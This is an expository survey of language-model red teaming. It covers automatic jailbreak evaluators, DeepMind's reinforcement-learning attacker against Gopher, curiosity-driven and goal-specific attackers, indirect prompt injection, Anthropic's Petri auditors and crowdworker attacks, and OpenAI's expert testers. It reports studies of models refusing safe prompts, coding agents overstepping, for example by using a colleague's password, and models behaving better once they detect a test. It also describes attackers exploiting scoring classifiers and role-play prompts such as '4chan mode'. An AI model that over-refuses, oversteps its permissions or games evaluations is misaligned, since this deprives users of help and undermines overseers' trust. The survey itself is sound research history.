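Many tests would be impractical without automatic scorers. RealToxicityPrompts requires about 2.5 million continuations per model. At five seconds each, one person would need almost 3,500 hours to read them, and would have to spend the same time on every new model. Using a different group of raters could also change the result.

Automatic scoring also allows different teams to run the same test. *HarmBench* makes this case for red teaming. It found that even the number of tokens a model may write has a large effect on attack success, and that earlier work had not standardised it. It proposed one set of harmful behaviours and one procedure for everybody. It also acknowledged that the classifier must be chosen carefully, because researchers working on attacks and on defences would all be trying to improve their scores against it, and an attacking model can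 even learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

Perspective is a poor example of a fixed scorer because Jigsaw could change it at any time. A classifier that researchers can download will give the same text the same score years later. Any errors will also stay the same, and other people can measure how often they occur.

Later scorers have also become better at judging whether an attack worked. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier evaluators greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. One reason was that jailbreaks tended to make the model less capable, so its answers were useless even when it stopped refusing. The paper's own evaluator scores how much useful information a response contains. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best one, JADES, breaks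 a harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The StrongREJECT evaluator came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES and the first set came from the same research project, which may have helped it there, but it also scored highest on the second.

Accuracy of this kind is enough to detect large differences. All eight of Wan and colleagues' evaluators gave refusal-direction ablation a higher success rate than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The same accuracy is much less helpful when attacks rarely work. JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of failed attacks as successes on Mu's second set. An evaluator that miscounted 4% of failed attacks and caught 90% of successful ones would report a success rate of almost 5% when the true rate was 1%. The error rate may be lower in ordinary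 testing, because that second set left out plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

Wan and colleagues advise researchers to check their scorer against a small sample that people have labelled. A random sample would be inefficient for rare failures, since 100 of their GCG responses would contain only about five successful attacks. Comparing several scorers first would help find these, since 39 of the 48 successful attacks in their data were among the 112 responses on which the eight scorers disagreed.

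## DeepMind's use of one language model to attack another, 2022

Automatic scorers could judge any number of replies, but in most chatbot safety work people still had to write the prompts meant to provoke harmful ones. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the prompts too. An attacking model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier flags the answer if it seems harmful.

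The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind made Gopher act as a chatbot by prompting it, without training it for conversation. The prompt came before each exchange and contained a description of a respectful, knowledgeable assistant and a sample conversation, and Gopher continued the text. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt.

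### What DeepMind took from earlier chatbot work

The paper opens by quoting Peter Lee's sentence about Microsoft's "critical oversight" over Tay, and keeps using the phrase for failures that human testers miss. It draws more on Facebook's work. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier, a smaller version of Gopher, on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, and compared their attacker with 2,598 opening questions that Facebook's crowdworkers had written. They also turned 20 offensive questions from the data into templates, and gave the attacker the most offensive conversations as examples to imitate.

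In Facebook's conversations the person always spoke first, so odd-numbered messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as even-numbered ones. The classifier learned this pattern from the data and overestimated how offensive the attacker's opening questions were. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, making the question the second message, the number flagged as offensive fell by a factor of 3.5.

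DeepMind's researchers reported that their classifier had a much higher F1 than Facebook's (87.5 compared with 80.8), although its accuracy was slightly lower (84.5% compared with 85.1%). They had probably calculated F1 for the safe messages. To score 87.5 on offensive messages at that accuracy, the classifier would have needed to correctly identify 54% of all the test messages as offensive, but only about 36% of Facebook's test messages were offensive. The two classifiers were probably about equally good.

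He and Glass (2019) and Yu and Sagae (2021), among others, had already attacked dialogue models automatically. Perez and colleagues objected that such methods generally found inputs that looked arbitrary or unintelligible, and that nobody had used them to learn where and why a model fails. The objection is fair when the inputs are gibberish, which ordinary users would never type. It may be less fair to Yu and Sagae, whose title, *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, suggests that they were trying to find a model's failures.

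### Four ways of writing questions

In the simplest method, zero-shot generation, the researchers gave the attacking model the words "List of questions to ask someone:" and let it continue, without requesting provocative questions. They collected 500,000 different questions this way, and the other three methods built on them.

Stochastic few-shot generation added five of these questions to the prompt as examples, favouring those more likely to have drawn offensive replies. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ was the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ was usually 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. For supervised learning, the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.

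The fourth method was reinforcement learning, in which the attacker writes questions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. For a question $x$ and reply $y$, the reward was

$$R(x,y) = -\ln\bigl(1 - r(x,y)\bigr)$$

This is 0.7 when the classifier is undecided ($r = 0.5$) and 4.6 when it is 99% sure that the reply is offensive. An attacker trained on this reward alone would tend to find one question that worked and repeat it. Perez and colleagues therefore started from the fine-tuned attacker, $\pi_0$, and penalised the new attacker, $\pi$, for moving away from it. Training minimised

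$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term falls as the expected reward rises. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the attacker's choice of words has moved from where it started. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the questions more varied but makes it harder for the attacker to specialise in the ones that work.

### Variety against success

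The table gives results for the 280-billion-parameter attacker and for Facebook's crowdworkers. Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with that of the others, so a lower score means more variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
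| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions. Reinforcement learning raised the share of questions that drew flagged replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". The attacking model mostly asked the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which drew creepy answers. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate but removed most of the variety in the questions.

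The figure of 18,444 is uncertain. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 2% of harmless replies, more than half of the total would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues recognised this risk and advised using a flawed classifier only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the attacker roughly matched the crowdworkers on both success and variety. But the crowdworkers had been trying to provoke Facebook's bots and had never seen Gopher. The comparison also used only their opening questions, some of which were pleasantries such as "Hello, how are you doing?" The crowdworkers had become more successful as a conversation went on, so people given several turns with Gopher would probably have done much better than 11.7%.

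Perez and colleagues noticed that the crowdworkers' questions were offensive much more often than the attacker's, and concluded that people and models find different faults. But the difference depends partly on the attacker's settings. When a smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, strongly favoured successful examples, 36% of its questions were offensive, the same share as for the crowdworkers. It also succeeded slightly more often than they did, and its questions were more varied.

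With thousands of failures, the researchers could look for patterns. They sorted the questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 clusters and listed the phrases most strongly associated with such replies. One was "this joke", which often introduced a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text. A developer could delete that joke before training the next model. Of the 100 phrases, 37 did not appear in Facebook's data, though some of these may have been peculiar to Gopher.

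Facebook's teams had used attacks to retrain their systems. Perez and colleagues proposed several fixes but left retraining the chatbot to future work. One proposal was to train the attacker and the target together, as OpenAI did four years later in *GPT-Red*.

### Private data, telephone numbers and unequal treatment

When a language model writes the attack questions, researchers can target a new harm by changing a sentence in its prompt. Perez and colleagues estimated that finding a suitable prompt usually took a few minutes. For some harms, they could also replace the classifier with an exact search, which leaves much less room to dispute what counts as a failure.

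DeepMind's researchers first searched the chatbot's replies to the original 500,000 questions for 13-word sequences that also appeared in its training text, and found 1,709 replies containing one. In 821 of these, the passage appeared only once in the training text, so even rare material could leak. One reply copied a list of favourite books from somebody's blog and presented them as the chatbot's own favourites.

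The attacking model then generated 100,000 questions about telephone numbers. The chatbot gave a number in 3,206 replies, and 479 of the different numbers it gave were in the training data. These included about 200 helpline numbers, some given in the wrong context, and real people's mobile numbers. In one reply the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. Similar questions produced 749 email addresses from the training data, but only one home address, which was apparently invented. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was unlikely to give out valid home addresses, which is reasonable for questions like these.

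To look for unequal treatment, Perez and colleagues had the attacking model list 10,000 groups of people and write questions that could be asked about any of them. Earlier studies had chosen the groups in advance, so they could miss some. The chatbot was more often offensive about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims. The researchers suspected that its prompt, which described it as respectful and inclusive, had led it to favour minorities. The list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so they recommended that people review any bias found this way.

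### Conversations that turn offensive

The researchers also let the two models talk for up to 16 messages, generating 4,000 conversations with each of several methods. When the attacker tried to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The chatbot was more likely to give an offensive reply when more of its previous replies had been offensive. Perez and colleagues concluded that a system should end such conversations as early as possible.

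The pattern has two plausible explanations, and only the first clearly supports that advice. A language model continues the text it is given, so one insult may make another more likely. But some conversations are about more provocative subjects, and these would contain more offensive replies throughout even if no reply influenced the next. A better test would replace the first offensive reply with a polite one and see whether the later replies improved.

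### Rewarding the attacker for novelty

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) took up the problem of the attacker repeating the same question. They built on the DeepMind method and used it as their baseline. They argued that the KL penalty could not solve the problem because it only keeps the attacker close to the original model and doesn't reward it for trying anything new. If the original model is bad at attacking, the penalty keeps the attacker bad at it too.

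They added two kinds of reward, so that the attacker maximised the expected value of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_E \ln \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

The third term rewards randomness in the attacker's choice of words. The $B_i$ terms reward novelty by comparing each prompt with everything the attacker has already generated during training, once by wording and once by meaning. Because repeating a prompt lowers its novelty reward, training pushes the attacker toward new prompts even after it finds one that works.

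Hong and colleagues also tested simpler remedies. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but reduced success, as it had at DeepMind. Sampling words more randomly helped, but much less than the novelty rewards. With all the new rewards, the attacker was about as successful as ordinary reinforcement learning at making a model continue film reviews offensively, and its prompts were much more varied. It was more successful than ordinary reinforcement learning against two models trained to follow instructions. Ordinary reinforcement learning was also erratic. In four runs against a version of GPT-3.5, it found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity. The curiosity-driven attacker found about 50,000.

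They then attacked a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies. The attacker, a model with only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic. One prompt asked how to tell whether a cat was a good friend. Llama 2 answered politely that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient, and the classifier gave this reply a toxicity score of 0.99. Another reply, scored 0.51, denied that college football was a real activity.

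Hong and colleagues printed 14 different replies. One or two are belittling, such as the claim that a Chinese cook cannot have done anything important, but most are confused. The classifier was trained on subtle hate speech, which often describes a group as incapable of something, and that may be why it reacted so strongly to a sentence about cats. The attacker earned the same reward for fooling the classifier as for provoking the target. A novelty reward can make this worse, because an attacker that searches more widely will also find more of the classifier's mistakes.

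Hong and colleagues had considered this risk. They checked replies from another target, Dolly, with two other toxicity classifiers, which gave very similar scores. They also compared their main classifier with GPT-4 and reported an F1 of 81, but their published counts give an F1 of 81 for the non-toxic replies and only 66 for the toxic ones. In a separate trial, 16 colleagues made 100 attempts to get a toxic reply from Llama 2, and none scored above 0.5. The researchers saw this as evidence of the attacker's strength, but it may equally mean that people trying to provoke an insult do not think of asking about unrelated subjects such as cats.

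### Giving each attack its own goal

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* split the problem in two. A language model first generated a large, varied set of goals, each with a yes-or-no test of whether the target's response had met it. Reinforcement learning then taught an attacker to achieve the goals it was given. Because the goals were already varied, the variety of attacks no longer depended entirely on the attacker.

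In the multi-step version, the attacker made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts that differed from its previous ones. Its attacks still tended to share a formula, such as a request for a satirical article, with only the subject changed. The researchers therefore tried a measure of variety that excludes the subject and compares mostly style.

They compared these methods with the earlier ones in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. The general success rate comes from OpenAI's moderation service, which flags unsafe text of any kind. Variety is the average difference in meaning between attacks, and higher is better.

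| Attacker | Response flagged as unsafe | Response met the goal | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 1% | – | 0.24 |
| DeepMind's reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Goal-specific rewards | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Goal-specific rewards, several attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| The same, rewarded for varied style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

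By the general measure, the new methods were somewhat less successful but produced much more varied attacks. The results in the middle column are weaker. The attacker's reward was the average of the moderation score and the goal-specific test, and it was often easier for the attacker to raise the first and ignore the second. So although the goals were varied, most of the successful attacks did not really meet them. The researchers acknowledged this and also wrote that the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to the human eye, whatever their variety score.

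The method worked better for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an assistant reads for its user. No general classifier can recognise this failure, because whether a response is right depends on the user's request. The goal-specific test was therefore the only measure of success, so the attacker could not neglect it. Reinforcement learning with several attempts succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 2% for a prompted model, and its attacks were almost as varied as the prompted model's.

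Narrower tests may also be harder to fool. OpenAI's researchers had seen some anecdotal signs of this but still described attackers that exploit the grader as an open problem.

### Automated auditors, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model converses with a target model and a judge model scores the transcript. Petri has the same three stages as DeepMind's method, but with a longer conversation. Anthropic did not credit the 2022 paper in its announcement, and the resemblance alone does not show that the method was passed on. Petri also tested for different harms. Its judge scored transcripts for deception, flattery, attempts to avoid being shut down and cooperation with dangerous requests, and its auditor could simulate software tools for the target to misuse.

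Petri's variety comes from researchers, who write a short description of each scenario. A capable general-purpose model, the auditor, acts it out, so no training rewards the auditor for repeating a trick. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to describe. Anthropic acknowledged that its first 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases. It added 70 more for *Petri 2.0* (2026) and later combined Petri with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

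Researchers have also become more careful about relying on one scorer. Petri 2.0's published results used two auditors and three judges from different companies. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of finding behaviours hidden in a model, the judge's scores were used to choose 50 of about 318 transcripts for an investigating agent to examine, much as Perez and colleagues had recommended using their classifier. *Value Probes* (2026) describes using one scoring prompt to guide a search through many possible conversations and a different one to grade the finished conversations. Using separate prompts makes it less likely that an attack will look successful only because it exploited the score that guided the search.

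Auditors now face a different trade-off, between getting a target to misbehave and keeping the test believable. Capable models often recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Petri 2.0 uses rewritten scenarios and a new classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%. But some targets then overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because the more realistic scenario surrounded it with ordinary material.

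One way to measure an audit's realism is to show a model the audit and a real conversation and ask which is more realistic. If the model cannot tell them apart, it will choose the audit about half the time. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate at which the model chose the audit rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the targets cheated on their tasks.

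Auditors may also have to choose between using computing power to make audits more realistic and using it to find more bad behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's moves before the auditor made it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the win rate from 10% to 26%, but the audits strayed further from the scenarios they were meant to test. When they spent a similar amount of computing power on longer audits with many branches, the worst branch showed more alarming behaviour but was much less realistic. They recommend the branching audits for finding as much bad behaviour as possible, and the more realistic audits when a model might be behaving well only because it has detected the test.

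In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent to avoid inventing most of the scenario. They cut each session partway through and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. A judge chose the continued sessions over other real ones 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that Petri had built from scratch.

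Each scenario had its own judge, which decided whether one particular overstep had occurred, such as using a colleague's password or overriding a lock on a file. The rate of overstepping ranged from 1% to 94%, depending on the scenario and the model. Each of the three models tested had the highest rate in a different scenario. An auditor that settled on a single successful scenario, as DeepMind's attacker settled on invisibility, would therefore have produced a misleading ranking.

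## Anthropic's 38,961 crowdworker attacks, 2022

While DeepMind was automating its attacks, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers made 38,961 attempts between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the attacks, along with the instructions, the pay and the statistical methods, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*.

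Ganguli and colleagues wrote that their approach was most similar to Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and to Google's work on its chatbot LaMDA. They argued for publishing the attacks partly because Facebook had already published its own. Ethan Perez, the first author of DeepMind's paper, also worked on Anthropic's. A companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), described how Anthropic trained its models on such attacks and used Facebook's conversations as an outside check.

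### Two replies instead of one

The table compares Anthropic's design with that of Xu and colleagues at Facebook.

| | Facebook, 2020 | Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,784 | 38,961 |
| Largest model attacked | 2.7 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Usual length | 7 exchanges | 1 to 4 exchanges |
| What the worker marks | How many people would find each reply unsafe | Which of two replies is more harmful, then the success of the whole attack from 0 to 4 |
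| What the data trains | A safety classifier | A preference model |

Anthropic's workers wrote a short description of their plan before each attack. Anthropic asked them to be creative, keep to one topic and avoid obvious profanity, but did not define harm. The conversations were shorter than Facebook's, which may have made the models look safer, since Facebook's workers had become more successful with each message.

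The main change was to have the assistant offer two replies at every step. The worker chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. This gave the worker two chances at each step to catch a bad reply. Each choice also produced a preference pair, a record of which reply was worse.

Google had used labels more like Facebook's. In *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the chatbot, each 5 to 10 turns long. They chatted naturally, raised sensitive subjects or tried to make LaMDA violate written safety objectives. Three other workers then judged each reply, which counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of them said it complied. Google trained LaMDA to predict these verdicts as well as to converse. The system could then write several candidate replies, drop those with a low predicted safety score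 and choose the best of the rest.

Google's LaMDA came in three sizes, from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. The larger versions were much safer than the smaller ones only with safety training. Anthropic followed Google in comparing models of different sizes. Thoppilan and colleagues also reported that most of their LaMDA testers found common faults but not rare ones, and recommended rewarding testers for finding new faults.

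### From an attack to a trained model

Suppose a worker asks the assistant how to ruin a neighbour's week. Reply A suggests letting down the neighbour's tyres, and reply B suggests leaving an angry note. The worker picks A as more harmful, so the pair goes into the data with B as the better reply.

The preference model reads the conversation and gives each reply a score, $r$, which should be lower for more harmful replies. The difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that people will consider B better than A:

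$$P(B > A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(A) - r(B)}}$$

Before training, the model might score A at 0.5 and B at 0.1, which gives B a 40% probability of being better. Training on this pair and thousands of others pushes the scores apart. If A falls to −1 and B rises to 1, the probability becomes 88%.

Anthropic used the finished preference model in two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant wrote 16 replies to each message, the preference model scored them, and the worker saw only the two highest-scoring replies. This takes a lot of computing power every time somebody uses the assistant. In RLHF, the scores served as rewards during training, so the finished assistant needed no further checks. Facebook's baked-in safety also needed no further checks, but it supplied the safe reply during training, which RLHF does not.

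The training included a KL penalty like the one on DeepMind's attacker, but Bai and colleagues set it so low that it typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. They also trained the preference model on pairs from a separate task, in which workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. A model trained to judge only helpfulness or only harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other, because a refusal is harmless but rarely helpful.

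### Four kinds of model in three sizes

Ganguli and colleagues tested four kinds of model, each in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The plain model's prompt contained one sample conversation, just enough to make it behave like an assistant. The prompted model's contained 14 that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The other two kinds started from the prompted model, and one added rejection sampling while the other added RLHF. Workers did not know which model they were attacking. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, were on the largest prompted model, because those conversations supplied the training pairs.

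The researchers measured an attack's success both by the worker's own rating of it and by the lowest score that the preference model gave to any of the assistant's replies in the conversation.

By both measures, the prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had made models much less toxic in earlier work at Anthropic. They suggested that the fixed openings in *RealToxicityPrompts* were less adversarial than a person in conversation. Facebook had seen the same pattern in 2020 with its calm-styled bot, a safety measure that passed a fixed test but failed against people trying to defeat it.

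Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack, although RLHF matched it at the largest size on the preference model's scores. The best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no such trend. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the trend appeared only in the preference model's scores, and RLHF had trained the assistants to get high scores from that kind of model. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they expected RLHF models to do well on the score by design. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

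Bai and colleagues had measured how misleading such scores can be. They trained a separate preference model on each half of their comparisons, then used one of the two to train an assistant. The two preference models agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the other did. Larger preference models were harder to exploit in this way. Anthropic paired each assistant with a preference model of its own size, so the larger assistants were also trained with preference models that were harder to exploit. This may explain the trend as much as the size of the assistants does.

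None of the models was reliably safe. In one published conversation, a model with rejection sampling answered a harmful question and became reluctant only as the requests got worse.

### Harmless because evasive

Ganguli and colleagues believed that rejection sampling worked partly because the chosen replies were evasive. Bai and colleagues also had a problem with evasiveness when they used RLHF. Some early versions of their model recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

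The researchers blamed the evasiveness on how they had collected the data. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, it tended to get worse. After the first exchange, the data contained few good answers to harmful requests, so the preference model learned mainly what to avoid. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored almost as well as anything else. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They reduced the evasiveness by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and advised others to let workers choose the better reply instead.

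In early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the less harmful reply, and these conflicting instructions often led to mistakes.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 conversations from the released comparisons, all of which workers had marked as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% contained what the researchers considered an acceptable response, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

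The researchers then trained three older models on the data and tested them on safe and unsafe prompts. They also tried a version of the data without prompts that mentioned identity terms such as "Muslim" or "gay".

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, no identity terms | Safe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, no identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
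| GPT-2 (large) | 61.2% | 49.2% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia | 44.2% | 39.3% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT | 62.5% | 59.3% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused almost nothing. Training on the attack data made models refuse more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones, and the over-refusal was uneven. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 20% of those about older people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the attack data than in the helpfulness data, and the models probably learned to associate such words with harm. Microsoft's Zo had failed the same groups because of a rule rather than training examples.

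Some of these problems come from how Chehbouni and colleagues ran their audit. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, including the nonsensical ones, whereas Anthropic used the pairs only to train a preference model. A preference model can learn something useful from a choice between two bad replies, but a model trained to imitate the preferred one learns to give bad replies. The audit also counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so some of the replies it counted were probably just confused.

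### The people who made the attacks

Anthropic recruited 307 workers through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance platform Upwork. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at attacking the models than others. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether these differences among workers could explain the differences between models. They adjusted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the stated plan and the platform, and found that the main results held.

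Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Payment by the set also rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a given letter for a given group, and changed only the letter and the group. The 38,961 attacks therefore include many near-duplicates.

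Anthropic took more care over the workers' well-being than the earlier chatbot papers had described. Its researchers interviewed people who had worked on content moderation at large technology companies and adopted much of their advice. The researchers warned workers about what they might see, let them choose their own topics and encouraged them to take breaks. They took extra precautions with a second task, reviewing other workers' attacks, which was open only to Upwork workers. These reviewers earned at least $20 an hour whatever their output, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared a chat channel with the researchers.

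The reviewers seemed to cope well. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. But these averages come from 49 responses by 15 people. The researchers sent the survey through the shared channel, and anyone the work had distressed might already have left. The ratings are also weak evidence about the hundreds of people on Mechanical Turk who made most of the attacks and had no such channel.

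### What the workers could not judge

Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 attacks on the largest prompted and RLHF models. Their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating. Facebook's workers had agreed about as poorly on what was offensive, so harm had not become easier to define in a larger project with newer models.

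Choosing between two replies was no easier. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only 63% of about 320 comparisons, some of them about helpfulness (guessing would give about 50%). Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unusually difficult. Their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, presumably because some careless or inconsistent choices by individual workers cancelled out in training. This effect can't correct a mistake that most workers share.

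The workers' shared lack of expertise is a more serious problem for technical subjects. Some workers asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that people who don't know about weapons or chemistry can't tell whether the answer would work. To them, a fluent but useless recipe may look more harmful than a terse and accurate one. The researchers proposed bringing in specialist organisations, as other developers soon did.

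The workers also missed some kinds of attack entirely. The models had been trained partly on code, but the researchers saw no requests for harmful code, such as a program to knock a website offline. Anthropic's staff also got the RLHF model to play a malevolent character or enter "4chan mode" by asking it to, an attack absent from the published data.

Most workers tried to elicit the harms that chatbot researchers had been studying for years. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks by subject, four of the five most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence and bullying. The other was non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating, and those attacks succeeded relatively often. Asking for bad advice therefore worked better than trying to provoke an insult, but workers were told to make the assistant "say something bad", which may not have encouraged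 many of them to ask for advice.

### What became of the workers' preferences

Anthropic began replacing human judgements of harm within months. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) describes training an assistant with human feedback on helpfulness only, while a language model judged harmlessness by a set of written principles. Human judgements had been least reliable on harm, and a written principle can at least specify that the assistant should give an explanation instead of a bare refusal.

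Later evidence suggests that AI labels work best with some human correction. *RLTHF* (2025) used GPT-4o to label the released Anthropic comparisons, then had people annotate a carefully chosen 6%. A model trained on the resulting labels did better than one trained entirely on human labels, and much better than one trained entirely on AI labels. However, another language model judged the outputs, and it may have shared some of GPT-4o's preferences.

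Researchers still use the 2022 comparisons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls them a standard benchmark for alignment research and trains on about 36,000 of the harmlessness pairs. Other researchers keep finding faults in them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for contradictory choices among similar records. It examined the most suspicious 5.3% of the collection, with a language model as referee, and identified 3,873 flawed records. In some, the worker had apparently preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The task was to click on the worse reply, so a worker who forgot this would leave that kind of record.

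Lack of expertise also remains a problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate technical material they don't understand may have no real opinion for a model to learn. It reports that ratings of the same dangerous content differed by as much as 100 points when only the wording of the prompt changed. A model trained on such ratings could also learn to react to wording, which would give attackers an easy way around its safeguards.

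Anthropic still uses crowdworkers in safety training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists their work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the card, the later stages of training aim to make the models behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. The card does not explain how much the workers' choices count relative to that document. Anthropic has made the precautions of 2022 more formal by writing wellness standards into its contracts with the platforms that supply the workers.

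## Who does the attacking: OpenAI's experts and DeepMind's matched participants

Anthropic's crowdworkers could not tell whether instructions for making a drug or a bomb would work, and raters at both Facebook and Anthropic often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each addressed one of these problems by changing who did the testing. OpenAI recruited specialists who could judge GPT-4's technical answers. DeepMind recruited members of groups that a chatbot might insult and asked them to judge what it wrote about their own group.

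### OpenAI's specialists

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. The Frontier Model Forum counts 41 experts, from fields including fairness, law, healthcare, chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and computer security. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, refers to "more than 50 experts". The larger number may include people who advised OpenAI without joining the red team.

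The experts worked in rounds. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest and adjusted it as results came in. The experts first tested an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, then versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI concentrated on these versions because the experts had struggled to get useful results from the base model, which only continued text. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testing a model before it has safeguards can reveal its underlying abilities, but not how safe the finished product will be.

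Microsoft followed a similar sequence when it built GPT-4 into Bing Chat. More than 20 of its own specialists explored the model before Microsoft added any safeguards. More than 50 then tested the product in weekly rounds, and Microsoft built larger test sets from the failures they found.

OpenAI also built automated tests for the older harms of hate speech, self-harm advice and advice on illegal acts, in which classifiers and people judged the model's responses to provocative prompts. These tests closely resembled chatbot safety research, which had much less precedent for the work with experts.

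### From causing offence to helping with harm

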